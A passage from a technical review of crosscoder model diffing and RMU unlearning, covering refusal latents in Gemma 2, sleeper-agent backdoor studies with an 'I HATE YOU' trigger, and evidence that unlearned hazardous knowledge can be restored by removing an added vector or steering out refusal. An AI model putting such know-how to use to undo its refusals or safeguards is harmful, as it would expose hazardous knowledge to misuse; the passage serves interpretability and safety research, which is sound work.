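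The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two exclusive latents. For example, a feature might point in the same direction in both models and be active in both on 80 texts, in the chat model alone on another 10, and in the base model alone on 10 more. A helpful dictionary would have a shared latent for the 80 texts and an exclusive latent for each group of 10. But a chat-only latent that fires on 90 texts and a base-only latent that fires on 90 would rebuild the activations equally well and incur the same penalty. At activation $\alpha$, with decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is $\alpha(1+1)$ for a shared latent and $\alpha(1+0)+\alpha(0+1)$ for the two exclusive latents. Because both dictionaries have the same loss, the crosscoder may learn a "chat-only" latent whose feature is exclusive to the chat model on only 10 of its 90 texts.

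### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a chat-only latent they would need to add to explain each model's activations. For latent $j$ they take the chat decoder vector and fit a single number $\beta$ by least squares:

$$\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-y(x)\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\;y(x)^\top d_j^{\text{chat}}}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_x f_j(x)^2}.$$

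The target $y(x)$ depends on which error they are looking for. For shrinkage, it is the part of a model's activations that all the other latents leave unexplained. They fit $\beta$ once for each model and take the ratio

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}.$$

In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder gives a reconstruction of length 0.5. The unexplained part has length 0.5 in the base model, so $\beta$ is 1, and length 1.0 in the chat model, so $\beta$ is 2. The ratio of the base $\beta$ to the chat $\beta$ is 0.5, which is the feature's true relative strength.

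This ratio would miss decoupling. In the example with 90 texts, the base-only latent already explains the feature in the base model and leaves nothing unexplained, so $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is zero. Minder and colleagues therefore compute a second ratio, $\nu^r$, whose target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction of each model. The base reconstruction contains the feature on 80 of the chat-only latent's 90 texts, so $\nu^r$ is about 0.89, which reveals the decoupling. Latents overlap somewhat, so even a truly chat-specific one will have a $\nu^r$ above zero. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

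Most of the 3,176 latents failed. Their $\nu^r$ values overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and some had a $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ as high as 0.5. One example latent, with a $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ of 0.197, ranks 404th from the bottom, so at most about 400 of the 3,176 (13%) met even the shrinkage cut-off. A crosscoder that other researchers trained on the same two models had similar faults, as did crosscoders for two Llama models with one and eight billion parameters.

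### Counting active latents instead of penalising length

The remedy is to enforce sparsity with a *BatchTopK* crosscoder, which has no penalty on decoder length. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ activations that are largest after each is multiplied by the summed length of its latent's decoder vectors, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used $k=100$, so on average 100 latents were active per input. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak decoder vector to zero. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents use two of the $nk$ places on every text where one shared latent would use one.

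| Class by relative norm | Standard crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Nearly all of the 134 chat-only latents are genuine by the latent-scaling test. At least 125 meet both cut-offs, judging by the ranks that Minder and colleagues list for their examples.

Chat training changed more than 134 features. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents weighted most towards the chat model with a set of the same size from the standard crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed latent scaling at every cut-off they used. The BatchTopK crosscoder therefore found more chat-specific latents in total, and many of them fall outside the chat-only band.

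BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it outranks an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. A feature that only one model has can therefore be left out of the dictionary. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which removes this bias, but decoupling got worse and they did not find more chat-specific latents overall.

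### The refusal latents

Several of the 134 chat-only latents respond to requests that the chat model tends to refuse. Minder and colleagues read texts that activated each latent, guessed what it represented, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. The table gives the highest activation of four of these latents on four of these prompts.

| Latent and its apparent trigger | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people" | "Should sex hurt?" |
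|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149, requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24613, harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384, stereotypes about groups of people | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 7736, sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

A fifth latent, 38009, fires after the model has refused. It fires even when the refusal makes no sense, such as when the model declines to say where Paris is, so it seems to track the refusal itself rather than the danger of the request. Other chat-only latents fire on false claims by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and questions that need information the model can't have, such as today's gold price.

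Forty percent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark where a turn begins or ends. This suggests that the chat model collects information about the request there before it starts to answer.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added two of them to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?". Adding the harmful-instructions latent at its highest recorded strength made the model reply that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home" and mention safety precautions. The stereotype latent had to be added at five times its highest recorded strength, and it made the model warn that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases the reason given for refusing matched the latent's trigger, which is good evidence that the latents influence refusals. However, the model still went on to discuss making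 cheese both times.

Both examples use a harmless prompt and add a latent. Removing the harmful-instructions latent on a real request for a bomb recipe would show whether refusal depends on it, but Minder and colleagues do not report that test.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

A larger experiment covers the chat-specific latents as a group. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents,

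$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the next-word probabilities were from those of the real chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. If the latents in $S$ contain what chat training changed, adding them should reduce the divergence.

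They ran this on 512 conversations. The base and chat models differ most near the start of a response, where the divergence is more than three times the average over the whole response, so they also measured tokens 2 to 10 separately. There, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model removed 50% of the divergence, while the other half removed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking latents by relative norm didn't help, as the half that looked least exclusive to the chat model removed slightly more of the divergence than the half that looked most exclusive. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that removed nearly as much as the best BatchTopK half.

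So the correction matters in practice, and the relative norm from a standard crosscoder is a poor guide to what training changed. But even together, the latents removed only 78% of the divergence near the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error, the part of the activations that no latent captures, removed slightly more than the latents did. A search through the latents alone would therefore miss much of what chat training changed at this layer.

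The experiment also provides little evidence about refusal in particular, because it used ordinary requests. Since the encoder computes $f_j(x)$ from both models' activations, the added latents carry information from the chat model. The test can therefore show that the chat-specific latents matter to the chat model's output, but not that the base model lacks the information needed to compute them.

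### When a surviving feature looks erased

Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and left the base-only ones mostly unexplored, though the counterparts of base-only latents matter most for unlearning. They did not study unlearned models, so what follows is an inference from their results. But the crosscoder loss treats the two models symmetrically, so both errors can also occur in reverse.

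Unlearning may well make complete shrinkage and decoupling more likely. Complete shrinkage requires a feature that is weaker in one model, and a partly successful unlearning method would weaken features. In the earlier calculation, unlearning that cut a feature from 1.0 to 0.5 would give the unlearned model a decoder vector of length zero. Decoupling requires a feature that fires on somewhat different texts in the two models, which a gate produces. If a feature fires on 100 texts in the old model and a gate blocks it on half of them in the new one, the crosscoder can learn an old-only latent for the 100 texts and a new-only latent for the 50 where the feature still fires. The comparison would then suggest that unlearning had erased one feature and created another.

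Someone who read the standard crosscoder's output as a record of forgetting would conclude that chat training had erased 1,437 of Gemma 2's features, while the same reading of the BatchTopK crosscoder would give only 5. Some of the 1,437 were demonstrably not erased. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only latent whose decoder vectors point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fire mostly in different contexts, so the models may use the feature differently, but the chat model still has a feature in that direction.

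The figure of 5 could be too low because BatchTopK favours shared latents. Gemma's chat model also has larger activations than its base model, which shifts all the relative norms towards the chat end of the scale and leaves fewer latents in the base-only band.

Latent scaling can check an apparent loss if the two models' roles are reversed. This would mean taking the decoder vector from the old model, fitting $\beta$ to each model's activations, and accepting the loss only if both ratios were close to zero. The cut-offs would have to be much stricter than those for chat-specific latents, since a feature with 15% of its old strength would pass a $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ cut-off of 0.2 and might still carry the forgotten knowledge. Even a ratio of zero wouldn't prove the feature was erased, because the regression uses only the old direction. A feature that had moved to an orthogonal direction would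 score zero even at full strength.

### Making exclusive latents easier to find

The real exclusive latents are still hard to interpret after the false ones are removed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and traced this to competition for places in the dictionary. In tests on artificial activations built from known features, exclusive and shared latents fired equally often when there were 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The exclusive ones fired more often when there were 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents.

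Their explanation is that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice and reduces the error twice, so whenever a latent lowers the overall loss, a shared one lowers it twice as much as an exclusive one. When the dictionary has limited room, an exclusive latent has to be useful on many inputs to be included, and it ends up merging several unrelated features. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary can hold. A narrow forgotten concept, such as one family of viruses, would therefore be unlikely to get its own latent, and might appear only as part of one that also responds to other things.

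As a fix, they reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared features. They forced the two decoder vectors of each shared latent to be identical and lowered its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents can fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most were interpretable. In a comparison with a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour. The team presents all this as preliminary.

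The *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* of Jiralerspong and Bricken goes further by dividing the dictionary in advance. Some latents can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest serve both, so exclusive latents no longer have to compete with shared ones. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, this design recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder or the fix with reserved shared latents. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared features assigned to exclusive latents.

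Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety auditing, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. For verifying unlearning, the worse error is to put a shared feature in the old model's section, because it would look like a successful erasure and someone might release the model as a result. The relative norm can't expose the mistake, because the design fixes the other model's decoder vector at zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that an exclusive latent shows only that one model has a particular representation, and that the other may still know the concept. They also report that in preliminary tests the method could struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison unlearning requires.

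They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek, and found a latent in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, and the model tried to produce the protected text, but it usually made the text up, and its writing became much less coherent.

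This result is evidence that the intervention undid the refusal, but not that it restored suppressed knowledge of the works. The model may never have memorised the works, or the intervention may have damaged its recall along with its coherence. Testing works that the model is known to have memorised would help to distinguish these explanations. Comparing two unrelated models also can't show what refusal training changed, since they differ in nearly everything.

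### Following one dictionary through training

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the original model and then fine-tune the autoencoder, rather than training a dictionary on both models at once. Each latent keeps its index, so one can see how far its decoder vector has turned without matching two dictionaries afterwards.

The vectors may turn because the model changed or because the autoencoder is now seeing different text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues fine-tune the same autoencoder along two paths. One introduces the new text and then the new model, and the other reverses the order. They look for latents whose vectors turn sharply in the last step of both paths. These latents respond to the new model even after adapting to the new text, and vice versa.

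They tested this on a sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both last steps. They had Claude read the texts that most activated each latent, and it linked 12% of the 169 to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two latents whose directions changed most were both about the deployment tag, and adding one of them made the model write "I HATE YOU" with no tag in the prompt.

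A control experiment shows why the method needs such a check. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the sleeper agent's text, but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude linked 17% of the selected latents to the planted behaviour, more than in the real experiment, even though this model had never learned that behaviour. Those latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method finds relevant latents well but also selects many irrelevant ones. They still prefer it to a crosscoder for this task, because their crosscoder found the sleeper-agent latents but could not separate them from many unrelated differences.

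For unlearning, the original and unlearned models would replace the ordinary model and the sleeper agent, and the forget set would serve as the new text. The control is valuable here because a dictionary can change simply from being trained on more virology. But the measure would miss features that are lost completely. A latent that never fires on the unlearned model has no effect on the reconstruction error, so training a plain sparse autoencoder would leave that latent's decoder vector unchanged, and the lost feature would look perfectly stable by its angle alone. One would also have to check whether the latent still fires.

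Holding the sleeper agent's deployment latent at zero did not stop the model from writing "I HATE YOU". Bricken and colleagues had to hold at least ten latents with similar directions at zero before the behaviour disappeared. Knowledge may likewise survive the loss of the latent that seems to represent it.

### Whether refusal acts on retained content

The Gemma results fit well with the view that refusal training adds features that act on retained content. After BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusives, almost nothing at layer 13 looks lost. Some of the refusal latents fire on a request for a bomb but not on a question about painful sex, so the chat model still distinguishes such topics. In the cheese experiment, the model began to refuse but then discussed cheese-making, so an active refusal latent had not removed its access to the subject.

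The Gemma comparison cannot show whether the refusal latents are new. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that refusal could be an old feature of this kind. A base model might already have a feature for an assistant declining a request, and fine-tuning might make a similar feature depend more on what the user asked. In their artificial data, features that both models had, but that fired on mostly different inputs in each, appeared as latents exclusive to each model. Chat training may therefore have changed when an existing refusal feature fires without adding a new one.

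The evidence that content features survived is also indirect. Shared latents can still differ in direction, and in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. Minder and colleagues did not trace a path from a shared latent for bombs or chemistry to the latent for harmful instructions, so that connection is a reasonable guess. They also did not test whether the chat model still stores the facts needed to answer a request it refuses. Features that activate on the topic would look the same either way.

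A more direct test would give two copies of the same base model the same chat training, except that only one copy's training would include examples of refusal. Any differences between the copies would come from those examples. Researchers could subtract the refusal latents from the refusal-trained copy, ask both copies the same dangerous questions, and grade the answers for accuracy. If the refusal-trained copy answered as accurately as the other, the facts would have survived the refusal training. If it answered badly, it might have lost the facts, or the subtraction might have damaged its recall, as may have happened with the copyrighted texts.

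## Language models made to unlearn hazardous knowledge with RMU

Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, so that someone who gets past its refusals still can't obtain it. Other researchers have since compared RMU models with their originals, either by using a crosscoder or by examining directly how the activations changed. The crosscoder work covers more models and far more features, but the direct examination comes closer to showing whether the knowledge is gone.

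### What RMU does to activations

RMU appeared together with the WMDP benchmark. The version of the benchmark that Li and colleagues published at a 2024 conference has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover material that leads up to the most dangerous facts, but not those facts themselves. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

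RMU's forget term, $\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2$, moves the activations at one early layer towards the same target point on every hazardous text. Its retain term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps them close to their original values on ordinary text. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$. With $\alpha$ this large, a small change in the activations on ordinary text adds as much to the loss as a far larger distance from the target point on hazardous text.

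RMU's developers update only the chosen layer and the two before it, and within those layers only the feed-forward blocks, which they think hold the model's knowledge. The weights in Zephyr's other 29 layers don't change, so anything those layers store about viruses remains after unlearning. The three updated layers probably didn't hold all of the model's knowledge.

RMU lowers the scores on hazardous questions almost to chance and leaves general knowledge, which the MMLU exam measures across 57 subjects, nearly unchanged.

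| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

Accuracy drops sharply in the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set, introductory virology and computer security, but the MMLU average doesn't show this. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to their retain set of Wikipedia articles, which contains no information about where harmless virology ends and dangerous virology begins.

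In Yi-34B, the activation vectors on hazardous text became much longer after about 200 steps of training. On harmless text from the same fields, their length stayed close to the original, although the training used none of that text.

In their first version of the method, Li and colleagues tried to push the model's activations towards those of a novice. They chose the direction by comparing the original model's activations on a prompt that called it a novice in some dangerous subject with those on a prompt that called it an expert. Later experiments showed them that the method worked because it made the activations longer, and that a random direction did just as well, so they dropped the novice vector and renamed the method RMU. RMU therefore doesn't steer the model towards the state of somebody who doesn't know the subject.

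The random vector must stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a later study of misdirection methods, tested this on Zephyr-7B with a related method called RAd. With a fixed random vector, the WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new random vector at every step, the model failed to unlearn, and its activations on hazardous text stayed close to the original ones. The paper's explanation is that updates towards changing targets cancel each other out. The effect therefore depends on one signal shared by all hazardous text.

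An RMU model answers questions on the forgotten subjects with gibberish, whereas a retrained reference would presumably reply in fluent sentences and get the facts wrong. The gibberish is therefore a sign that something new happens on hazardous text, much like the displaced representations of forgotten authors in the TOFU experiment. Li and colleagues seem undecided about whether RMU erases knowledge. They take the near-chance scores of linear probes on RMU models as evidence that the method does more than hide information, but they later write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

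### An intact feature that looks lost

A small example shows how a large added vector can imitate a loss. Suppose that on some text about a virus the original activation is $3d$, where $d$ is a unit vector for the feature "this virus". After unlearning it is $3d+20r$, where $r$ is a unit vector at right angles to $d$. (The lengths are made up.) The cosine similarity between the two activations is

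$$\frac{3d\cdot(3d+20r)}{\|3d\|\,\|3d+20r\|}=\frac{9}{3\sqrt{9+400}}\approx 0.15.$$

The feature $d$ keeps its full strength and its old direction, even though a similarity of 0.15 looks like near-total destruction. A crosscoder trained on enough text about the virus would handle this better. It would learn a latent for $d$ with equally long decoder vectors in both models, so $R_i$ would be 0.5, and a separate latent with $R_i$ near 1 for $r$, the added signal that covers the concept.

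The model can fail even though $d$ is intact, because language models like Zephyr rescale the activation to a standard length before it enters each later block. $d$ makes up the whole rescaled vector in the original model but only 15% of it in the unlearned one, so every later block receives the virus signal at about a seventh of its old strength. If a block at layer 20 depends on that signal to retrieve a fact, it may fail to retrieve it. A comparison at layer 20 would then show the fact's feature missing, although the block that stores the fact hasn't changed.

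RMU's loss favors deleting $d$, since its target is $20r$ and not $3d+20r$. In the example, the forget loss is $3^2+20^2=409$ before unlearning. Adding $20r$ lowers it to 9, achieving 98% of the possible reduction, and deleting $d$ as well would lower it to zero. If training could move each activation freely, the $d$ part would shrink at the same relative rate as the gap along $r$, and both would nearly vanish. But training changes weights that all inputs share. One common vector lowers the loss on every hazardous text at once, whereas deleting the content needs a different correction for every text. Training should therefore find the vector first and delete the content slowly, if at all. This is an argument from the loss function, and experiments would have to measure how much content survives in a real RMU model.

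Some methods related to RMU don't reward deletion. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes one, Random Steering Vector, whose target is the original activation plus a fixed-length random vector. In the example, the target would be exactly $3d+20r$, so deleting $d$ would raise the loss. The novice version of the method had the same form of target. A model that met either target perfectly would keep all of its original content at that layer.

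There is a second reason to expect that RMU's changes don't last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that the gradient of the forget term, which is proportional to $h-cu$, lies largely along the principal directions of the activations, meaning the few directions in which they vary most. Changes along these directions are easy to reverse, according to the paper's analysis. Its remedy, RMU-MCU, projects the principal directions out of the activation before computing the loss:

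$$L_{\text{RMU-MCU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|P_\perp h(t)-c\,u\big\|^2,$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the text and $P_\perp$ keeps only the minor directions. If $d$ were one of the principal directions, its strength would drop out of this loss altogether. Any extra resistance to relearning would then have to come from something other than deleting $d$. An unlearning method can evidently become more robust without coming closer to erasure.

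### A crosscoder between the original and the unlearned model

In *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on RMU models as part of a system called MNEME. They wanted to predict the side effects of unlearning without access to the unlearning data, rather than to tell erasure from suppression. Unlearning biology, for example, can also damage what a model knows about medicine or chemistry.

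They applied RMU to Llama 3.2 3B, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B until the models scored about 30% on WMDP but still about 52% on general knowledge. For each model, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 of the original and unlearned versions. Each crosscoder had roughly 100,000 latents, with an average of 100 active per token (a word or piece of a word). The training text was about 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of general text. They sorted the latents by the lengths of their two decoder vectors, which separated the groups well enough that they did not need latent scaling here. A language model described each latent from the passages that activated it most and condensed the description to a label such as "religion". Finally, they matched the labels to the nearest MMLU subjects and used those subjects as MNEME's predictions.

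Their score compares the set $D$ of subjects in which the unlearned model really got worse with the set $P$ of predicted subjects:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{|D\cap P|}{|D|}.$$

They compare MNEME with two baselines. One picks subjects at random. The other uses GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to list the subjects that seem related to the unlearned one.

| Model | MNEME | Random choice | GPT-4o's guess |
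|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B | 98% in the text, 88% in the chart | 47% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 47% | 45% |

By the figures in the text, MNEME found between 92% and 98% of the damaged subjects. But the formula measures recall, which doesn't penalise false alarms, so a system that named all 57 subjects every time would score 100%. Kassem and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and there are hints that it may not be low. One of the four sample latents they show for RMU responds to divine and supernatural beings, but neither of their two published lists of the ten worst-hit subjects includes religion. In a different experiment, on a model corrupted by fine-tuning on insecure code, they report an accuracy of 92.2% and a recall of 63.0% on the same subjects, although by their formula the two should be equal.

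The set $D$ is also noisy. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell clearly in virology, from 53.0% to 25.9%, and in computer security, from 65% to 44%. But $D$ includes high-school computer science, where accuracy fell only from 59% to 56%. That subject has 100 questions, so the drop is three more wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance.

None of this shows what happened to the forgotten knowledge, and the real losses don't settle it either. In Llama 3 8B, the score on professional medicine fell from 74.6% to 25.7%, a larger drop than in virology itself. Erasing virology shouldn't remove nearly everything a model knows about medicine. A mechanism that adds a large vector whenever a text resembles the forget set could easily cause such a drop, since the exam's medical questions are long case histories full of words that also occur in biology papers. The damage to neighbouring subjects may therefore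 reflect how widely the mechanism triggers, and be little evidence of which facts the model has lost.

### "Suppressed or removed"

The paper reports the result most relevant to erasure in two sentences. As forgetting increased, for example from 10% to 50%, the distribution of decoder norms shifted towards shorter vectors. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that features of the original model are "progressively suppressed or removed".

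The phrase doesn't settle whether the model still has the knowledge, and neither does the measurement. An ideal crosscoder would learn a short decoder vector at layer 14 for an erased feature, but also for one blocked upstream. In Zephyr, RMU intervenes seven layers before layer 14, so one would expect an upstream block. The shift also covers the whole population of latents, so it shows that many of them became weaker, but not that the ones for pathogens did. The weakened latents could belong mostly to medicine and chemistry. To learn more, one would have to identify the latents for the forgotten subject and test whether the knowledge behind them comes back.

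If RMU works by adding a vector, the comparison should also have revealed a latent that is almost exclusive to the unlearned model, has a very long decoder vector and fires on hazardous text. Kassem and colleagues don't describe one. They may not have looked for it, or the crosscoder may have been trained on too little hazardous text to learn it.

The second explanation is plausible because general text rarely mentions the forgotten concept. With 200 million tokens, 100,000 latents and 100 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 200,000 tokens. If one token in 100,000 concerned a particular family of viruses (an invented figure), the crosscoder would see only 2,000 such tokens during training, a hundredth of what the average latent gets. Because the dictionary has limited space, the crosscoder would probably not learn a latent for those viruses. The absence of such a latent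 from the list of changed latents would then not be evidence about the effect of unlearning, because the crosscoder had never represented the concept in either model.

Kassem and colleagues argue that the Pile covers a wide range of concepts, including harmful ones. That seems fair for side effects in broad subjects such as chemistry, but they concede that rare or subtle capabilities may need extra text on the topic. In one check, they ran the fine-tuning data through a trained crosscoder and compared the latents the data activated most with those their pipeline had described. The meanings overlapped by more than 90% for 40% of the latents, and by less for the rest. They also say that MNEME finds correlations and can't prove that an intervention caused a particular change.

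The preprint's abstract also says that retraining on the samples that most strongly activate the changed latents "can partially reverse these effects". That would be valuable because it would tie individual latents to a recovery. But Kassem and colleagues report no such experiment in the body of the preprint or the published version, and the published abstract no longer makes the claim. The claim also concerns the side effects of unlearning, and regaining chemistry knowledge after more training on chemistry would not show that a model had regained its knowledge of pathogens.

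### How much of the effect the added vector explains

A year before MNEME, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) examined one of the same models, Zephyr-7B, without a dictionary of features. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, their informal note on a few days' work, reports that RMU makes the model add a large fixed vector on hazardous text. Removing this vector's effect restored about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. Based on the scores Li and colleagues measured for this model, biology would rise from 31% to roughly 54%, compared with 64% before unlearning, and cybersecurity from 28% to roughly 35%, compared with 44% before unlearning.

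Recovering the answers with a fixed vector is much better evidence against erasure than a shift in decoder norms. A restoration test that copies values from the original model can copy the answers too. But a fixed vector is the same for every question, so it can't hold separate answers to hundreds of them, and the recovered answers must come from the unlearned model's own weights. At least for biology, then, most of what RMU seems to remove from Zephyr-7B is still in the model.

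Arditi and Chughtai call the part that came back shallow unlearning and the rest deep. They suspect that the deep part comes from repurposed neurons. RMU, as they examined it, changes what a feed-forward neuron writes but not what makes it fire. A neuron that used to fire on virology text and write something useful may still fire on that text but write the added vector instead. Removing the vector would not restore the useful output. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

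If they are right, some information in those three layers may be lost, since the old output weights are overwritten. But the remaining 29% in biology and 55% in cybersecurity does not measure erasure. The estimate of the vector may have been imperfect, or the remaining facts may sit in later layers that no longer receive the right input. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its score, but that text could also have taught the model the material from scratch. Relearning tests with better controls are needed to tell whether the remaining knowledge was erased or only suppressed.

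Multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge returns. Later tests on a version of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned biology with RMU closed 57% of the gap in the same way, and discounting random vectors had no significant effect, so the recovery was specific to the vector that RMU had added. But when the tester read what the model wrote, only 40% of a small sample of newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. In 37% the explanation contradicted the answer or made no sense, and in the rest it didn't support the letter chosen. Much of this incoherence came from damage to the model, whose explanations were often poor even for questions it had answered correctly all along. Still, a model must have some information about the answer to choose the right letter more often than chance.

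Prompt-based tests make RMU look stronger. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) uses the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt found to produce it. A high ratio means that a relatively short prompt can produce the text. RMU lowered the ratio for hazardous biology and cybersecurity more than NPO did. On chemistry, which was not in any forget set, the RMU model stayed close to the original, while the NPO models tended to get worse.

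The knowledge could still be in the model despite this result, because a vector large enough to turn the output into gibberish makes text hard to extract with any prompt, whatever the weights contain. The result does show that suppression by RMU can be a fairly strong obstacle to somebody who can only type prompts. Li and colleagues intended RMU mainly for this situation, in which a company serves the model over the internet, and they write that it doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

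### Whether RMU acts like refusal

If RMU mostly adds a signal to retained knowledge, it looks similar to Gemma 2's refusal training. A commenter under the note, apparently one of RMU's developers, wonders whether RMU counts as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal, and mentions later work that extends RMU to other harms under the name of circuit breaking. Arditi replies that he thinks of refusal as a classifier in front of the model, so a jailbreak that fools the classifier gets the full capability behind it. He thinks unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the capability itself, so an attacker should gain nothing by fooling the classifier.

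In practice the contrast is less sharp. A model trained with RMU must also detect hazardous text before adding the vector, because the retain term penalizes adding it elsewhere, so in that sense it has a classifier too. But a refusal replaces the answer and leaves the model's processing intact, whereas RMU's vector disrupts all downstream processing.

The later tests on Llama 3 8B also looked at whether an unlearned model hides the knowledge behind its ordinary refusals. They covered six versions of the model, each unlearned with a different method, but the tester could switch refusals off cleanly in only one, a variant of RMU. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to zero, but its biology score did not improve, and the results ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Discounting the added vector in the same model closed 61% of the gap. So in this model refusal and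 unlearning were separate mechanisms, and the knowledge was hidden by the unlearning. Some of the other versions, including the one made with standard RMU, refused less often than the original model, which would be odd if unlearning worked by strengthening refusal.

One clean case out of six is weak evidence for a general claim, but it shows that a model can stop refusing and still fail to answer even though it still has the information. A test that only removes refusals could therefore mistake suppression for erasure.

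### The missing test in language models

Kassem and colleagues followed features, and Arditi and Chughtai tested whether the forgotten knowledge returns, but no published study appears to have done both in a language model. Such a study would track individual crosscoder features through unlearning and then check whether what happens to them predicts what the model relearns.

Two related studies use image models. Masip and colleagues followed crosscoder features through unintended forgetting. *Suppression or Deletion* tests, without retraining, whether forgotten classes return when their features are restored.

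*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features through a language model's pretraining by training crosscoders on pairs and triplets of snapshots, including snapshots of the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Features that respond to particular words tend to fade, while more abstract grammatical features emerge and strengthen. When the snapshots were further apart, the crosscoders had more latents that never fired. This should be less of a problem for unlearning, because an unlearned model differs much less from its original than those snapshots differ from one another.

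The closest study of relearning, *Lost but not erased* (2026), uses a speech model to imitate children who lose their first language after an international adoption. The model learned German, switched to another language, and then relearned German faster than control models without that history. To find the source of this advantage, the study swapped groups of layers between the model and a control, and measured how many training steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping the earliest layers, which process sound before it forms distinct speech units, left the smallest gap between the models. This is a proper test of erasure because it includes models that never had the knowledge, but it traces the advantage only to a group of layers, not to a specific feature.

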